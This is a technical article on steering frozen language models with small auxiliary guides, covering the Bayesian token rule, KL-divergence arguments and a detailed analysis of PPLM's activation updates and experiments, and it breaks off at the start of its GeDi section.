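# Steering a Frozen Language Model with a Small Auxiliary Model: PPLM, GeDi, FUDGE and Token-Level Guidance

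## How a guide can change the next token without changing the model

A language model generates text one small piece, or token, at a time, choosing each according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens. Guided decoding steers the output of such a model, called the *base model*, without changing the model itself. At each step, a second component called the *guide*, usually much smaller, scores the possible next tokens, and these scores raise some probabilities and lower others. Researchers have used the technique to keep text to a topic or tone and to make toxic output rarer.

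Three papers shaped this approach. In *Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered a model with 345 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) using only a list of topical words or a classifier with about a thousand parameters. In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) used a guide with 345 million parameters to steer a base model with 1.5 billion. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) built lightweight classifiers that need only the base model's output probabilities. The methods differ considerably, but all three start from Bayes' theorem, and the rule it yields is short enough to derive in full.

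### From logits to a chosen token

Language models process text as *tokens*, which include common words, fragments of rarer ones, and punctuation marks. The tokens so far, including any prompt, form the *prefix*. The model uses the prefix to compute a raw score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives a set of probabilities called the *next-token distribution*. Adding the same number to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged, but adding about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to a single logit doubles that token's odds against each of the others. GeDi and FUDGE steer the model by adjusting individual logits in this way.

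Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that predicts one token at a time also defines a distribution over complete documents.

Once the model has produced a probability distribution over possible next tokens, a decoding method picks one. *Greedy* decoding takes the most probable token. *Sampling* draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, often after discarding the less probable tokens. *Top-k* sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws from those. *Top-p* sampling instead keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a question about the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts more probability on Canberra than on any other city but leaves some for Melbourne,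 Sydney and Perth, so sampling will sometimes return a wrong answer that greedy decoding would have avoided. However, greedy decoding tends to produce repetitive text. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, still reports that weakness and finds greedy decoding in wide use.

None of these settings changes the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. A *frozen* model is one whose weights stay fixed. Someone who cannot or does not want to retrain a model can still change its logits, or its *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce the logits.

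An *attribute* is a property that the finished text should have, such as being about space, being formal, or containing no insults. A short program can check some attributes, such as whether a given word occurs. Others need a *classifier*, a model that takes a text and returns the probability that it has the attribute. Both methods evaluate the whole text, but the base model assigns probabilities one token at a time. This mismatch causes much of the difficulty in guided decoding. For example, the opening words "The film was hardly" don't settle the tone of a review, but a guide must still give the tone a score at that point.

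### Fine-tuning, control codes and weighted words

The direct way to get formal text out of a model is *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on formal text. Dathathri and colleagues object that every new attribute requires another round of training on the entire model. Yang and Klein point out that a collection of formal text differs from the model's original training text in many ways besides formality, and it is hard for the model to learn formality without also learning the other differences. In their example of a Spanish-to-English translator, formal English is pointless if the meaning of the Spanish gets lost. Fine-tuning also cannot rule out a forbidden text, as Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*. It can only make the text rarer, because a softmax over finite logits never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

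Keskar and colleagues built control into CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters, by training it from the start on 140 gigabytes of text in which each passage began with a *control code* for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular Reddit forum. Training took about two weeks on 256 processor cores of a specialised machine-learning cluster. A model trained to write text of a class named by a label at the start is a *class-conditional language model*. Given the opening words "A knife", CTRL uses the horror code to write about a scream and a spider, and the reviews code to write about a contented customer and a rating of 4.0.

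Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that CTRL produces high-quality text, because it is trained on exactly the conditional distribution one wants. But its codes are fixed before training, so they don't help a user who wants to control an attribute they don't cover. Krause and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the CTRL paper, add that a code specifies a kind of text to imitate, which is of little help to a user who mainly wants to avoid something, such as toxicity. They also say that text generated under a code tends to resemble the code's source, whatever the prompt.

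One can also ask for the desired text in a prompt. In 2019 this was a weak option, and Keskar and colleagues described prompts as a rough guide or starting point. Prompting has since become a standard way to adapt a model to a task, but Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, note that good prompts take expertise to write and that slight changes in wording can change performance considerably. Fine-tuning, meanwhile, has become more expensive as models have grown to tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. There is still a case for steering a model while it writes, though it differs somewhat from the case in 2019, when the alternative was mainly retraining.

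*Weighted decoding*, a simpler ancestor of the founding guides, multiplies next-token probabilities by a set of scores and renormalises. In *Hafez*, which describes a poetry generator, Ghazvininejad, Shi and colleagues (2017) applied it in logarithms, adding 5 to the score of any word the user requested and subtracting 5 from the score of any word the user banned. They also included adjustable weights for sentiment, alliteration and other features. In *What makes a good conversation?*, See, Roller and colleagues (2019) tried the same technique on small talk and found that it worked only within a range of weights that varied from example to example. A moderate bonus for rare words made replies more specific, but a large one produced gibberish. A bonus for question words could produce "Who? When? How?", while a penalty on them also discouraged harmless sentences such as "I'm learning how to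 knit".

These scores apply to each word as it stands, but the attribute is a property of the full text, which has not been written yet. A harmless word can still lead to a bad continuation, so a better score would account for the text likely to follow.

### The exact rule

Probability theory determines what that score should be, and the easiest place to start is rejection sampling. The base model writes many complete texts, and we discard those that lack the attribute. The remaining texts follow the *target distribution*, which is the base model's own distribution over whole texts, conditioned on the attribute being present. If three texts in ten have the attribute, it takes about 3.3 drafts on average to get one that does. If one in ten thousand has it, the average is ten thousand drafts, which is impractical for most purposes.

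A token-by-token rule can reach the same distribution without discarding anything. Write s for the prefix, v for a candidate next token and a for the attribute, and let p stand for probabilities under the base model. The chance that the next token is v *and* that the finished text has the attribute factors in two ways, depending on which event comes first:

p(v | s) × p(a | s, v) = p(a | s) × p(v | s, a)

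Dividing both sides by p(a | s) gives Bayes' theorem for a single token:

p(v | s, a) = p(v | s) × p(a | s, v) / p(a | s)

The new probability of a token is its base probability times the probability of the attribute after the token is added, divided by the probability of the attribute before it is added.

The *success probability* of the prefix, h(s) = p(a | s), is the chance that the base model, continuing from s without guidance, ends up with a text that has the attribute. A token's factor is above one if the token raises this chance and below one if it lowers it. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a theoretical paper on forcing models to obey a formal grammar, proves the rule in this form and identifies it as a Doob h-transform. The mathematician J. L. Doob used this construction in the 1950s to condition random processes on a later event.

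The new probabilities already sum to one because the success probability of a prefix equals the average of the success probabilities one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The rule's denominator is the same for every candidate token, so a program can skip it, add the logarithm of p(a | s, v) to each logit, and let the softmax normalize the result. At a given step, a guide therefore only needs to get the *ratios* of the success probabilities right across the candidate tokens, not the probabilities themselves.

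So much for one token. What happens to a whole text x, with tokens x₁ to xₙ, when every step follows the rule? The base probabilities multiply to p(x), as they always did. The correction factors multiply to

[h(x₁) / h(start)] × [h(x₁x₂) / h(x₁)] × … × [h(x) / h(x₁…xₙ₋₁)] = h(x) / h(start)

because every intermediate success probability occurs once above the line and once below it. Only the two ends survive. At the end of the text nothing is left to chance, so h(x) is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it does not. At the start, h is simply the overall rate at which the base model produces the attribute from the given prompt; call this rate Z. A text with the attribute therefore comes out with probability p(x)/Z and a text without it with probability zero, which is precisely the target distribution.

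Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022) use the same multiplication in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*. Their method, NADO, trains a small network to estimate the success probabilities. They also prove that no other set of next-token probabilities gives the target distribution, so any departure from the rule, however sensible it looks at each step, produces a different distribution over texts.

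The argument also holds when the final judgement is a probability instead of a yes or no. If a classifier gives the finished text a 70 per cent chance of being formal, then h(x) is 0.7, the same terms cancel, and the text's weight before normalisation is p(x) × 0.7.

### Two tokens, worked through

Suppose the first token of a text can only be A or B. The base model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4. The finished text has the attribute one time in ten if it starts with A and six times in ten if it starts with B.

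| First token | Base probability | Success probability | Product | Exact new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.30 | 1.0 |

The products sum to 0.30, the overall rate of the attribute. Dividing each product by 0.30 gives 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so B is now much more likely than A, although A was more likely under the base model. Rejection sampling gives the same result. Out of a hundred unguided texts, sixty begin with A and forty with B. Discarding those without the attribute leaves six that begin with A and twenty-four that begin with B, so one in five of the remaining thirty begins with A.

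Users often want stronger control than this, and most methods offer a *guidance strength*, a number that sets how far the guide may move the base model. In weighted decoding, it is usually an exponent on the guide's score. In the example, A falls to 0.04 at strength 2 and returns to 0.6 at strength 0, where the guide has no effect. Krause and colleagues set the exponent above 1 to get stronger control. Yang and Klein mention this option but decline it because it departs from the Bayesian rule. Strength 2 does depart from it, and the text no longer follows the target distribution, even with a perfect guide. But a user who wants very positive reviews may not care how often the base model would have written them.

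A simpler method lets the base model write freely and intervenes only where a token would violate the requirement. In this example, it bans the final tokens that violate the attribute and rescales the probabilities of the others. Every finished text then has the attribute, but the first choice is unaffected. A keeps its probability of 0.6, three times its share in the target distribution, so most texts start with A, after which the base model would have succeeded only one time in ten. The ban then forces these texts into whatever acceptable ending is left.

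Kim and colleagues illustrate this in ordinary language. If the word "malaria" is banned, the target distribution contains fewer texts that open by saying mosquitoes raise the risk of something, because such texts tend to lead to the banned word. A program that only deletes "malaria" from the list of candidates starts the mosquito sentence as often as before and then has to finish it some other way. A *required* word causes the opposite problem. If a program only prevents the text from ending until "trophy" has occurred, the early part of the text is no more likely than usual to be about something that might involve a trophy.

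*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an example from earlier work that is small enough to count every text. A model writes strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The grammar allows all sixteen strings that begin with 1, but only one that begins with 0, which is 00000. The target distribution gives each of these seventeen strings a probability of 1/17. Masking, the usual practice in grammar-constrained software, removes each token that would make the string invalid. Both first digits are valid, so the model still picks 0 half the time. Every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. The exact rule corrects this at the first digit. The success probability is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, so the rule changes the even split to 1/17 for 0 and 16/17 for 1.

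### How close the target stays to the base model

Many distributions satisfy a requirement perfectly. For example, a program that always prints the same polite sentence is never rude. The target distribution is preferable because it is, in a precise sense, the one that departs least from the base model.

As Kim and colleagues explain informally, conditioning doesn't change the relative odds of texts that have the attribute. Suppose the base model gives "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" a hundred times the probability of the same sentence with "Africa". If both sentences have the attribute, the first is still a hundred times more likely under the target distribution, so conditioning preserves what the base model has learned about potatoes.

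The formal version uses *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions q and p over texts,

KL(q‖p) = the average, over texts x drawn from q, of ln( q(x) / p(x) )

in units called nats. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is not symmetric, so the order matters. Let g be the target and q any distribution that always satisfies the attribute. On the allowed texts g(x) is p(x)/Z, so ln(q/p) equals ln(q/g) plus ln(1/Z). Taking the average over q gives

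KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖g) + ln(1/Z)

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖g) cannot be negative, so the only minimum is at q = g. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) states this result for a wider class of requirements, such as "half of all texts should mention a woman". Kim and colleagues give a short proof for the simple case.

The formula also gives the minimum divergence from the base model that steering requires, ln(1/Z) nats, which depends only on how rare the attribute is in the base model's own writing. In the A and B example, where Z is 0.30, the minimum is 1.20 nats; for an attribute that occurs once in ten thousand texts, it is 9.21. The ban on final tokens diverges from the base model by 1.59 nats in the example. The excess of 0.38 over the minimum equals the ban's divergence from the target, and all of it comes from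 the first token.

The NADO paper prints the divergence in the opposite direction, as KL(p‖q), which averages over the base model's texts. If the base model can write even one text that violates the attribute, this average is infinite for every q that always satisfies the attribute, because q gives that text zero probability and the ratio inside the logarithm becomes infinite. Minimising the divergence therefore cannot select among these distributions. The error does not affect the rest of the derivation, because the formula that Meng and colleagues state as the solution is the correct target distribution, and their token rule follows from it.

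*Attention Meets Reachability* shows that, at a single step, masking agrees with true conditioning only if every permitted token has the same success probability. When the success probabilities differ, the divergence at that step is at most the logarithm of the ratio between the largest and the smallest. In the example the ratio is 6, so the bound is 1.79 nats, well above the actual divergence of 0.38. Though loose, the bound depends on the right quantity, because a mask does harm where some permitted tokens are much more likely to lead to success than others. A guide can help at those steps.

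### What a guide has to estimate

The rule is exact and fits on one line, but it requires h, the success probability of a prefix, which is impractical to compute directly. A program would have to add up the probabilities of all continuations that have the attribute, and their number grows exponentially with length.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if P ≠ NP (the widely believed but unproved claim that some problems are hard to solve although their solutions are easy to check), there are base models and requirements for which no efficient model can generate the target distribution token by token. In the proof, the base model writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and the requirement is that the solution be correct, which is quick to check. The target distribution contains only solvable puzzles, so an efficient next-token rule for it would reveal whether a puzzle has a solution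 from the puzzle's probability alone. If P ≠ NP, no efficient method can do this for every puzzle.

This worst-case result does not establish how well a guide can do on sentiment or politeness, which do not involve solving logic puzzles. Some cases are also easy. If the base model is an n-gram model, which predicts each word from the last few, one can compute the exact distribution for requirements such as the presence or absence of a word. If the requirement concerns only the opening of the text, one can write that opening and let the model continue.

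A middle option is to estimate the chance that the finished text will meet the constraint. Özgü and colleagues do this for grammars, and their results give a fair indication of what a very small guide can achieve in favourable conditions. They generated 1,000 unconstrained texts per grammar with the base model, labelled each by whether it parsed, and trained a guide to predict the label from the candidate token and the parser's current state. One version of the guide is a plain logistic regression. With all of these inputs, the guides brought the output four to five times closer to the target in KL divergence than masking did, on average across grammars, and took at most 1.25 times as long. The conditions were favourable because the parser's state captures much of what matters about the prefix for the grammar. Tone and toxicity have no comparable summary, so a guide for them has to work from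 the text itself.

A guide for such attributes also has to be fast. The rule requires a success probability for each candidate token at each step, so an ordinary classifier would have to run once per candidate, over a vocabulary that typically exceeds 20,000 tokens. Yang and Klein score only the 200 tokens that the base model finds most likely. The published experiments also do not sample from the full guided distribution that the theory describes. Dathathri and colleagues sampled from the top ten tokens, and Krause and colleagues decoded greedily with a repetition penalty. In the example, greedy decoding would always choose B, although one in five texts under the target distribution begins with A. Even a perfect guide would therefore not have produced the target distribution in those experiments. The actual guides were imperfect, and their errors can build up over the length of a text.

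The three founding methods use different substitutes for the missing probability that the finished text will have the wanted attribute. PPLM shifts the next-token distribution by moving the base model's activations in the direction that raises a classifier's score. GeDi compares two next-token predictions from small class-conditional language models, one for the wanted class and one for its opposite. FUDGE trains a classifier to predict, from the prefix alone, whether the finished text will have the attribute.

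## PPLM: moving the model's activations along a classifier's gradient

The activations that PPLM moves are numbers the base model has stored about the prefix. Dathathri and colleagues compute whether raising or lowering each number would increase the guide's score, then shift each one slightly in its own direction.

The stored numbers are *keys* and *values*. The base model in these experiments is GPT-2, a transformer, so each of its layers draws on earlier tokens when it processes a new one. For every token, each layer keeps a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Programs save both in a cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. In this model, the cache holds about 49,000 numbers per token. Earlier tokens affect later predictions only through this cache, so changing it can redirect the rest of the text.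 Dathathri and colleagues describe such changes as "gradual reinterpretations of the past".

### One decoding step

To choose the next token, PPLM goes through the following steps:

1. The base model runs forward from the newest token and the cache H, and returns a next-token distribution.
2. The guide converts the result into log p(a), the logarithm of its estimate that the attribute is present.
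3. A backward pass computes the gradient of that score, which measures how fast the score would change with each number in the cache. Training uses the same calculation, but there it adjusts the weights.
4. The program adds a small multiple of the gradient to a correction, ΔH, which starts at zero. It repeats steps 1 to 4 between three and ten times, each time from the corrected cache.
5. The base model runs forward again with the cache H + ΔH. The program blends the new distribution with the original one, keeps the ten most probable tokens and draws one of them.

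The update in step 4 is

ΔH ← ΔH + α × g / ‖g‖^γ, where g is the gradient of log p(a | H + ΔH)

The step size α sets the guidance strength, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient, computed separately for each layer. The exponent γ controls how much that length affects the size of the update. With γ = 1, the setting used for sentiment, every update has length α regardless of the gradient's length.

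Dathathri and colleagues treated word lists differently, because a listed word should appear somewhere in the passage but not at every position. They divided the gradient by a power of the largest gradient length so far in the text, which makes the update small when a listed word is unlikely to come next. They also changed only the keys and values of the five most recent tokens, whereas the classifier's gradient changed the whole cache.

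Each correction continues to affect later tokens. In *run pplm*, Uber AI's script implementing the method, the altered cache carries over to the next position, where the script adds a new correction to it. The script also runs the base model separately over the text so far to get the original distribution for comparison.

All this makes PPLM slow. Ordinary generation takes one forward pass per token. In the script, three updates with a word list take 5 forward and 3 backward passes per token, and ten updates with a classifier take 22 forward and 10 backward. GeDi avoids the backward passes. *Plug and Play Counterfactual Text Generation for Model Robustness* (Madaan, Bedathur and Saha, 2022) adapted PPLM to rewrite existing sentences, for example from negative to positive, using about 100 gradient steps.

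### Two brakes on the gradient

Following the classifier's gradient alone ruins the text. *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (Madotto, Molino and Liu, 2019) gives "great great great great great" as the kind of string that results from optimising only for positivity. The gradient moves the activations toward whatever the classifier scores highly, including activations that no sensible text would produce. PPLM has two safeguards against this.

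The first is a penalty on the KL divergence between the modified and original next-token distributions. The program subtracts 0.01 times this divergence from the guide's score before computing the gradient. When two values of ΔH would raise the score equally, the gradient therefore favours the one that disturbs the base model's predictions less.

The second safeguard, *geometric-mean fusion*, leaves the cache alone and acts on the probabilities just before the draw. If p is the original distribution and p̃ the modified one, the program samples from

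p_final(v) ∝ p̃(v)^η × p(v)^(1−η)

with η between 0.8 and 0.95. (Dathathri and colleagues write γ_gm for this exponent.) At η = 1 fusion has no effect, and at η = 0 the original distribution returns. Suppose the altered cache has multiplied one token's odds against another by 100. Fusion reduces this factor to 100^η, which is 63 at η = 0.9 and 40 at η = 0.8. So it ties each draw to the base model's own preferences, though loosely, and a large enough change in the cache still gets through.

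The step size matters more than either safeguard. Dathathri and colleagues steered continuations of "The potato" towards science at a range of step sizes. At 0.01 the text was a readable passage about health research. At 0.03 some samples were still readable, while others got stuck repeating "experiment", a word on the science list. At 0.1 the text was almost entirely that word. To avoid this, they used a smaller step or stopped all updates after the first 20 tokens.

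### The word list and the classifier

The simpler guide is a list of words, or *bag of words*. The list for space has 18 entries, such as "planet", "orbit" and "astronaut". With w₁ to wₖ for the listed words, the score is

log p(a) = log( p(w₁) + p(w₂) + … + p(wₖ) )

where each p is a next-token probability under the modified model. In other words, the score is the log-probability that the very next token is on the list. It requires no training and no labelled data, only somebody to write the list.

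Raising this score also raises the probability of related words that are not on the list. In a science sample that begins "The issue focused", the words "question" and "philosophers" appear before the first listed word, "laws". Dathathri and colleagues regard this as the main advantage of changing activations over changing logits. Changing the activations can shift the text's whole subject, whereas adding a bonus to the logits of listed words can't make an unlisted word more likely at that step.

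Because the sum is inside the logarithm, the gradient favours words that are already probable. It is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual words, with each word weighted by its share of the list's total probability. If one listed word has a probability of 0.01 and three others have 0.0001 each, the first receives 97 per cent of the weight. *PPLM Revisited* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), an independent reproduction, tried the list "sport, classify, representation, instance" without a prompt, and most of the resulting text was about sport. Giving the rarer words extra weight in the sum brought the text closer to technical subjects.

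For attributes that a word list captures badly, PPLM uses a single-layer classifier. Its input is the average of the base model's *hidden states*, the vectors its last layer produces for each token. These vectors have 1,024 entries, so the classifier needs only 1,025 parameters per class. Dathathri and colleagues trained the sentiment classifier on sentences from film reviews, labelled on a five-point scale, and then applied it to openings such as "The potato" and "The country".

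To include the effect of the next token, the classifier needs a hidden state for a token that does not exist yet. Every token has an *embedding*, the vector that represents it at the model's input. The program averages all the embeddings, weighted by the modified next-token probabilities, and feeds the average to the base model as if it were a token. It does this instead of drawing a token at random because a random draw is discrete, so no gradient passes through it. Techniques for getting round this exist, but Dathathri and colleagues expected them to slow convergence.

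Blending the embeddings makes the calculation differentiable but biases it. The vector halfway between the embeddings of "delicious" and "awful" doesn't correspond to any word, and the classifier's score for a continuation with that vector may not equal the average of its scores for the two real continuations.

Both guides thus evaluate the text only about one token ahead, whereas the exact rule uses the probability that the *finished* text will have the attribute. The word list replaces this with the probability of a listed word at the next position, and the classifier replaces it with a score for the text so far plus one blended token. The classifier was also trained on complete sentences, although it has to score fragments during generation. The activations may contain some information about where a sentence is heading, which the classifier could use, but it was not trained to predict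 how an unfinished sentence will end. This short view works well for topics, since a text about space tends to mention space throughout, but not for a rhyme at the end of the next line. PPLM failed when Yang and Klein tested it on couplets.

### What the gradient and the reranking each contribute

The evaluated version of PPLM also uses *reranking*. The program writes ten complete drafts, discards the repetitive ones and keeps those with the best guide scores. To separate the effects of reranking and the gradient, Dathathri and colleagues compared the base model, reranking alone, the gradient alone, and both together. The topic tests used seven word lists and 20 openings such as "In summary", which gave 420 texts per variant. The sentiment tests used 15 openings and 90 texts per variant. Three annotators compared each pair of texts for the attribute and rated each text's fluency from 1 to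 5.

| Variant | On topic | Fluency, topic texts | Intended sentiment | Fluency, sentiment texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Reranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Gradient only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Gradient and reranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

Topic control comes almost entirely from the gradient. Reranking can only choose among drafts that the base model writes, so it helps little if few of ten drafts concern religion. With reranking included, the share of texts on topic ranged from 27 per cent for the military list to 69 per cent for politics.

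For sentiment, reranking alone did slightly better than the gradient alone and produced far more fluent text. Dathathri and colleagues say this differs from the topic result because the base model often writes something negative without any steering. Stricter selection probably contributed too, because the program kept the best three of every ten drafts in the topic experiment but only the best one in the sentiment experiment.

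The separate results for each attribute support the base-rate explanation and make the gradient look less dependable. For positive texts, the gradient alone raised accuracy from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent. For negative texts, it raised accuracy only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, while reranking alone reached 54.8. With a third classifier, for clickbait, the gradient alone lowered the share of texts with the attribute from 36.3 to 33.3 per cent, while combining it with reranking reached 60.7. The two methods complement each other in all three cases. Steering seems to produce both more good candidates and more bad ones, and reranking then removes many of the bad ones.

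The drop in fluency to 2.79 is the clearest harm in the table, but it did not show up in perplexity, the automatic measure. Average perplexity was 42.1 for the base model and 41.8 for the gradient alone, where lower means less surprising text. Without human readers, evaluators would have concluded that the classifier's gradient did the text no harm.

### Against CTRL and weighted decoding

Dathathri and colleagues also compared the full method, with reranking, to other ways of controlling a model. Annotators rated the texts in pairs, so PPLM's score differs between comparisons.

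| Task and rival method | Rival: attribute present | PPLM: attribute present | Rival: fluency | PPLM: fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, CTRL | 50.0% | 56.0% | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Topic, weighted decoding | 35.7% | 47.8% | 3.48 | 3.87 |
| Sentiment, CTRL | 76.7% | 70.0% | 3.54 | 3.36 |
| Sentiment, weighted decoding | 18.9% | 61.1% | 3.67 | 3.75 |

PPLM roughly matched CTRL, which has more than four times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model it steered. The topic comparison covers only the five topics for which CTRL has a suitable code, with 20 CTRL texts each. The average combines very different results, since CTRL was on topic in every text about religion but in only a quarter of the legal ones. PPLM also had ten drafts to CTRL's one.

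PPLM was much more accurate than a GPT-2 that other researchers had fine-tuned for positivity. PPLM reached 84.4 per cent, while Dathathri and colleagues report the fine-tuned model's accuracy as 13.3 per cent in one place and 26.7 per cent in another.

The result for weighted decoding is more puzzling. For topics, this method multiplied the probability of every listed word by 11 before renormalising, and its weaker result fits the argument about unlisted words. For sentiment, it applied the exact rule from the previous section, using the classifier's score for the prefix plus the candidate token in place of the success probability. Yet it produced the intended sentiment only 18.9 per cent of the time, about the same as the unguided model in the ablation.

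A likely reason is that the classifier averages over tokens. Once the prefix contains 50 tokens, one more contributes about 2% of the average, so all candidates receive nearly the same score and the distribution hardly changes. PPLM avoids this by dividing the gradient by its norm, so even a weak signal produces a full-sized step. If this explanation is right, the experiment shows that a whole-sentence classifier is poorly suited to guiding single tokens, but it is only weak evidence against weighting the logits in general. Reranking, which was not applied to weighted decoding, also explains part of the gap, although the gradient alone still scored about twice as high in the ablation.

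### Reproducing the topic control

The ICLR Blog Track researchers found PPLM harder to use than the published samples suggest. When they ran the released code on the prompt "The potato" with the military word list, only one of three texts contained a military word. After they adjusted the settings as the PPLM paper recommends, all three did, but the military content had no real connection to potatoes. They then tried 400 combinations of settings, and those that lowered perplexity tended to make the text more repetitive.

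The prompt influenced the topic more than the word list did. Without a prompt, a list of 50 machine-learning terms produced vaguely technical text that was not about machine learning, while the prompt "The model is trained on the Iris dataset" produced text about machine learning even without the list. Combining the two also worked, which suggests that the list helps most when the base model is already close to the topic.

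In another test, the researchers used lists of common English words to try to make the writing simpler. With a list of the 2,000 most common words, the share of the text made up of those words rose from 68 to 84 per cent. The result scored as easier to read than unguided text on two readability formulas and harder on two others. The guide had raised the frequency of listed words, which is what it measures, but the researchers wanted simpler writing.

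### The detoxification test

PPLM can also steer away from an attribute by reversing the sign of the gradient. Dathathri and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on a public collection of toxic comments and tested it with *adversarial triggers*, nonsensical strings optimised by automated search to make GPT-2 produce racist text. They generated 50 texts for each of ten triggers, with and without steering, and four volunteers labelled them. Steering reduced the share of toxic texts from 63.6 to 4.6 per cent, and the share fell for every trigger. The test did not use reranking.

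With ordinary prompts the effect was small and inconsistent. The prompts were single words for groups of people, again with 50 texts each.

| Prompt | Toxic before steering | Toxic after steering | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asians" | 10% | 6% | 0.23 |
| "Jews" | 12% | 4% | 0.07 |
| "Blacks" | 8% | 10% | 0.36 |

None of these changes is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The rise for the third prompt is one additional text, five instead of four, so it is no evidence that steering increased toxicity. But the two falls are weak evidence that steering helped. For making a deployed model less toxic, this table matters more than the trigger results, because ordinary users will hardly ever type the triggers.

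The triggers may also be unusually easy to disrupt. The search tuned them to the behaviour of the unmodified GPT-2, so changing the cache could stop them from working even if the change had little to do with toxicity. A comparison with random changes of the same size would have settled this, but the experiment did not include one.

### Why the output follows no known distribution

Dathathri and colleagues present PPLM as a way to sample from the target distribution, with a method inspired by *Langevin sampling*. This is a technique for drawing samples from a distribution that is too complicated to sample directly. It starts from some point x and repeats the step

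x ← x + (σ²/2) × (gradient of log p(x)) + random noise of variance σ²

The gradient pulls x towards probable regions, and the noise lets it visit less probable ones too. The full version, the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm, adds an acceptance test that sometimes rejects a move and leaves x where it is. These rejections exactly cancel the errors caused by the finite step size. After enough steps, x visits each region in proportion to that region's probability under p.

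PPLM takes the idea from image generation. In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) combined an image generator with a replaceable classifier. They left out the acceptance test, which requires computing p(x) itself, and tolerated some error as a result. They kept the noise in their general sampler and explained that without it, the procedure becomes plain hill-climbing and the samples tend to end up at one or a few peaks, even from different starting points.

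PPLM omits the Langevin sampler's noise and acceptance test. It takes three to ten deterministic steps, and the only randomness comes from sampling each token, which the program never revises. Madotto and colleagues wrote that PPLM implements the sampler "approximately", with "important differences" from both the original algorithm and the image version.

The example with tokens A and B from the previous section shows how much the differences matter. The exact rule multiplied B's odds by 6 and raised its probability from 0.4 to 0.8. Suppose that a single number in the cache adds directly to B's logit, and that both of the guide's success probabilities are correct. With γ = 1, each update increases this number by α. Ten updates with α = 0.03 add 0.3 to the logit, which multiplies B's odds by 1.35 and raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.47.

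If B's success probability were only slightly higher than A's, the ten updates would be just as large and the result would again be 0.47, even though the exact rule would hardly change anything. More updates would not converge on the right answer either. In the original example, the gradient keeps pushing B's probability up beyond 0.8, and the KL penalty, with its coefficient of 0.01, is too weak to stop it before B has practically all the probability. The final probability therefore depends on the step size and the number of steps. In a real cache of thousands of numbers, a step of 0.03 may shift the logits much more than it does here, but the size of the shift still has no fixed relation to the success probabilities. The blended embedding adds a further error.

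Later methods put the noise back. Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) examined three of them in *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation* and showed that, in general, none converges to its intended distribution. The difficulty is that Langevin sampling assumes a continuous space, whereas text consists of separate words. One of the three, MuCoLa, introduced by Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov in *Gradient-based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, starts with noise in place of the entire text and refines all positions together with Langevin steps. It moves each position to a new point and then replaces that point with the nearest word embedding, which distorts the probabilities.

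Du and colleagues checked this on a toy language with two words, small enough that they could compute every probability. MuCoLa came close to the correct distribution at some step sizes but never matched it exactly. COLD, an earlier method, was far off.

They then built samplers that do converge. These propose actual words and apply an acceptance test, which ensures that if the current text is drawn from the target distribution, the text after the next step is too. In their experiments, these samplers generally produced more fluent text and satisfied the requirements better than the flawed ones. However, convergence is guaranteed only in the limit of many steps, and the samplers have to revise a whole text repeatedly, so they don't generate it word by word as PPLM does.

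At a step size of zero, PPLM samples from the base model as usual, because ΔH stays at zero, the modified and original distributions are the same, and fusion changes nothing. No step size above zero corresponds to the target distribution in the way that an exponent of 1 does in weighted decoding with a perfect guide, so users have to find a suitable strength by trial and error for each model and guide. In the notes to their released code, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues warn that the best settings for the models supplied there differ from those in the paper by a factor of about five.

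## GeDi: comparing two class-conditional language models

GeDi (short for "generative discriminator") changes only the next-token distribution, so it doesn't need PPLM's extra passes through the base model. Krause and colleagues trained the guide, a separate language model, by fine-tuning a smaller GPT-2 on texts that each begin with a label. After the words "It was", such a model gives "wonderful" a higher probability under a positive label than under a negative one. GeDi uses such differences to score every token in the vocabulary.

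### A classifier made from two predictions

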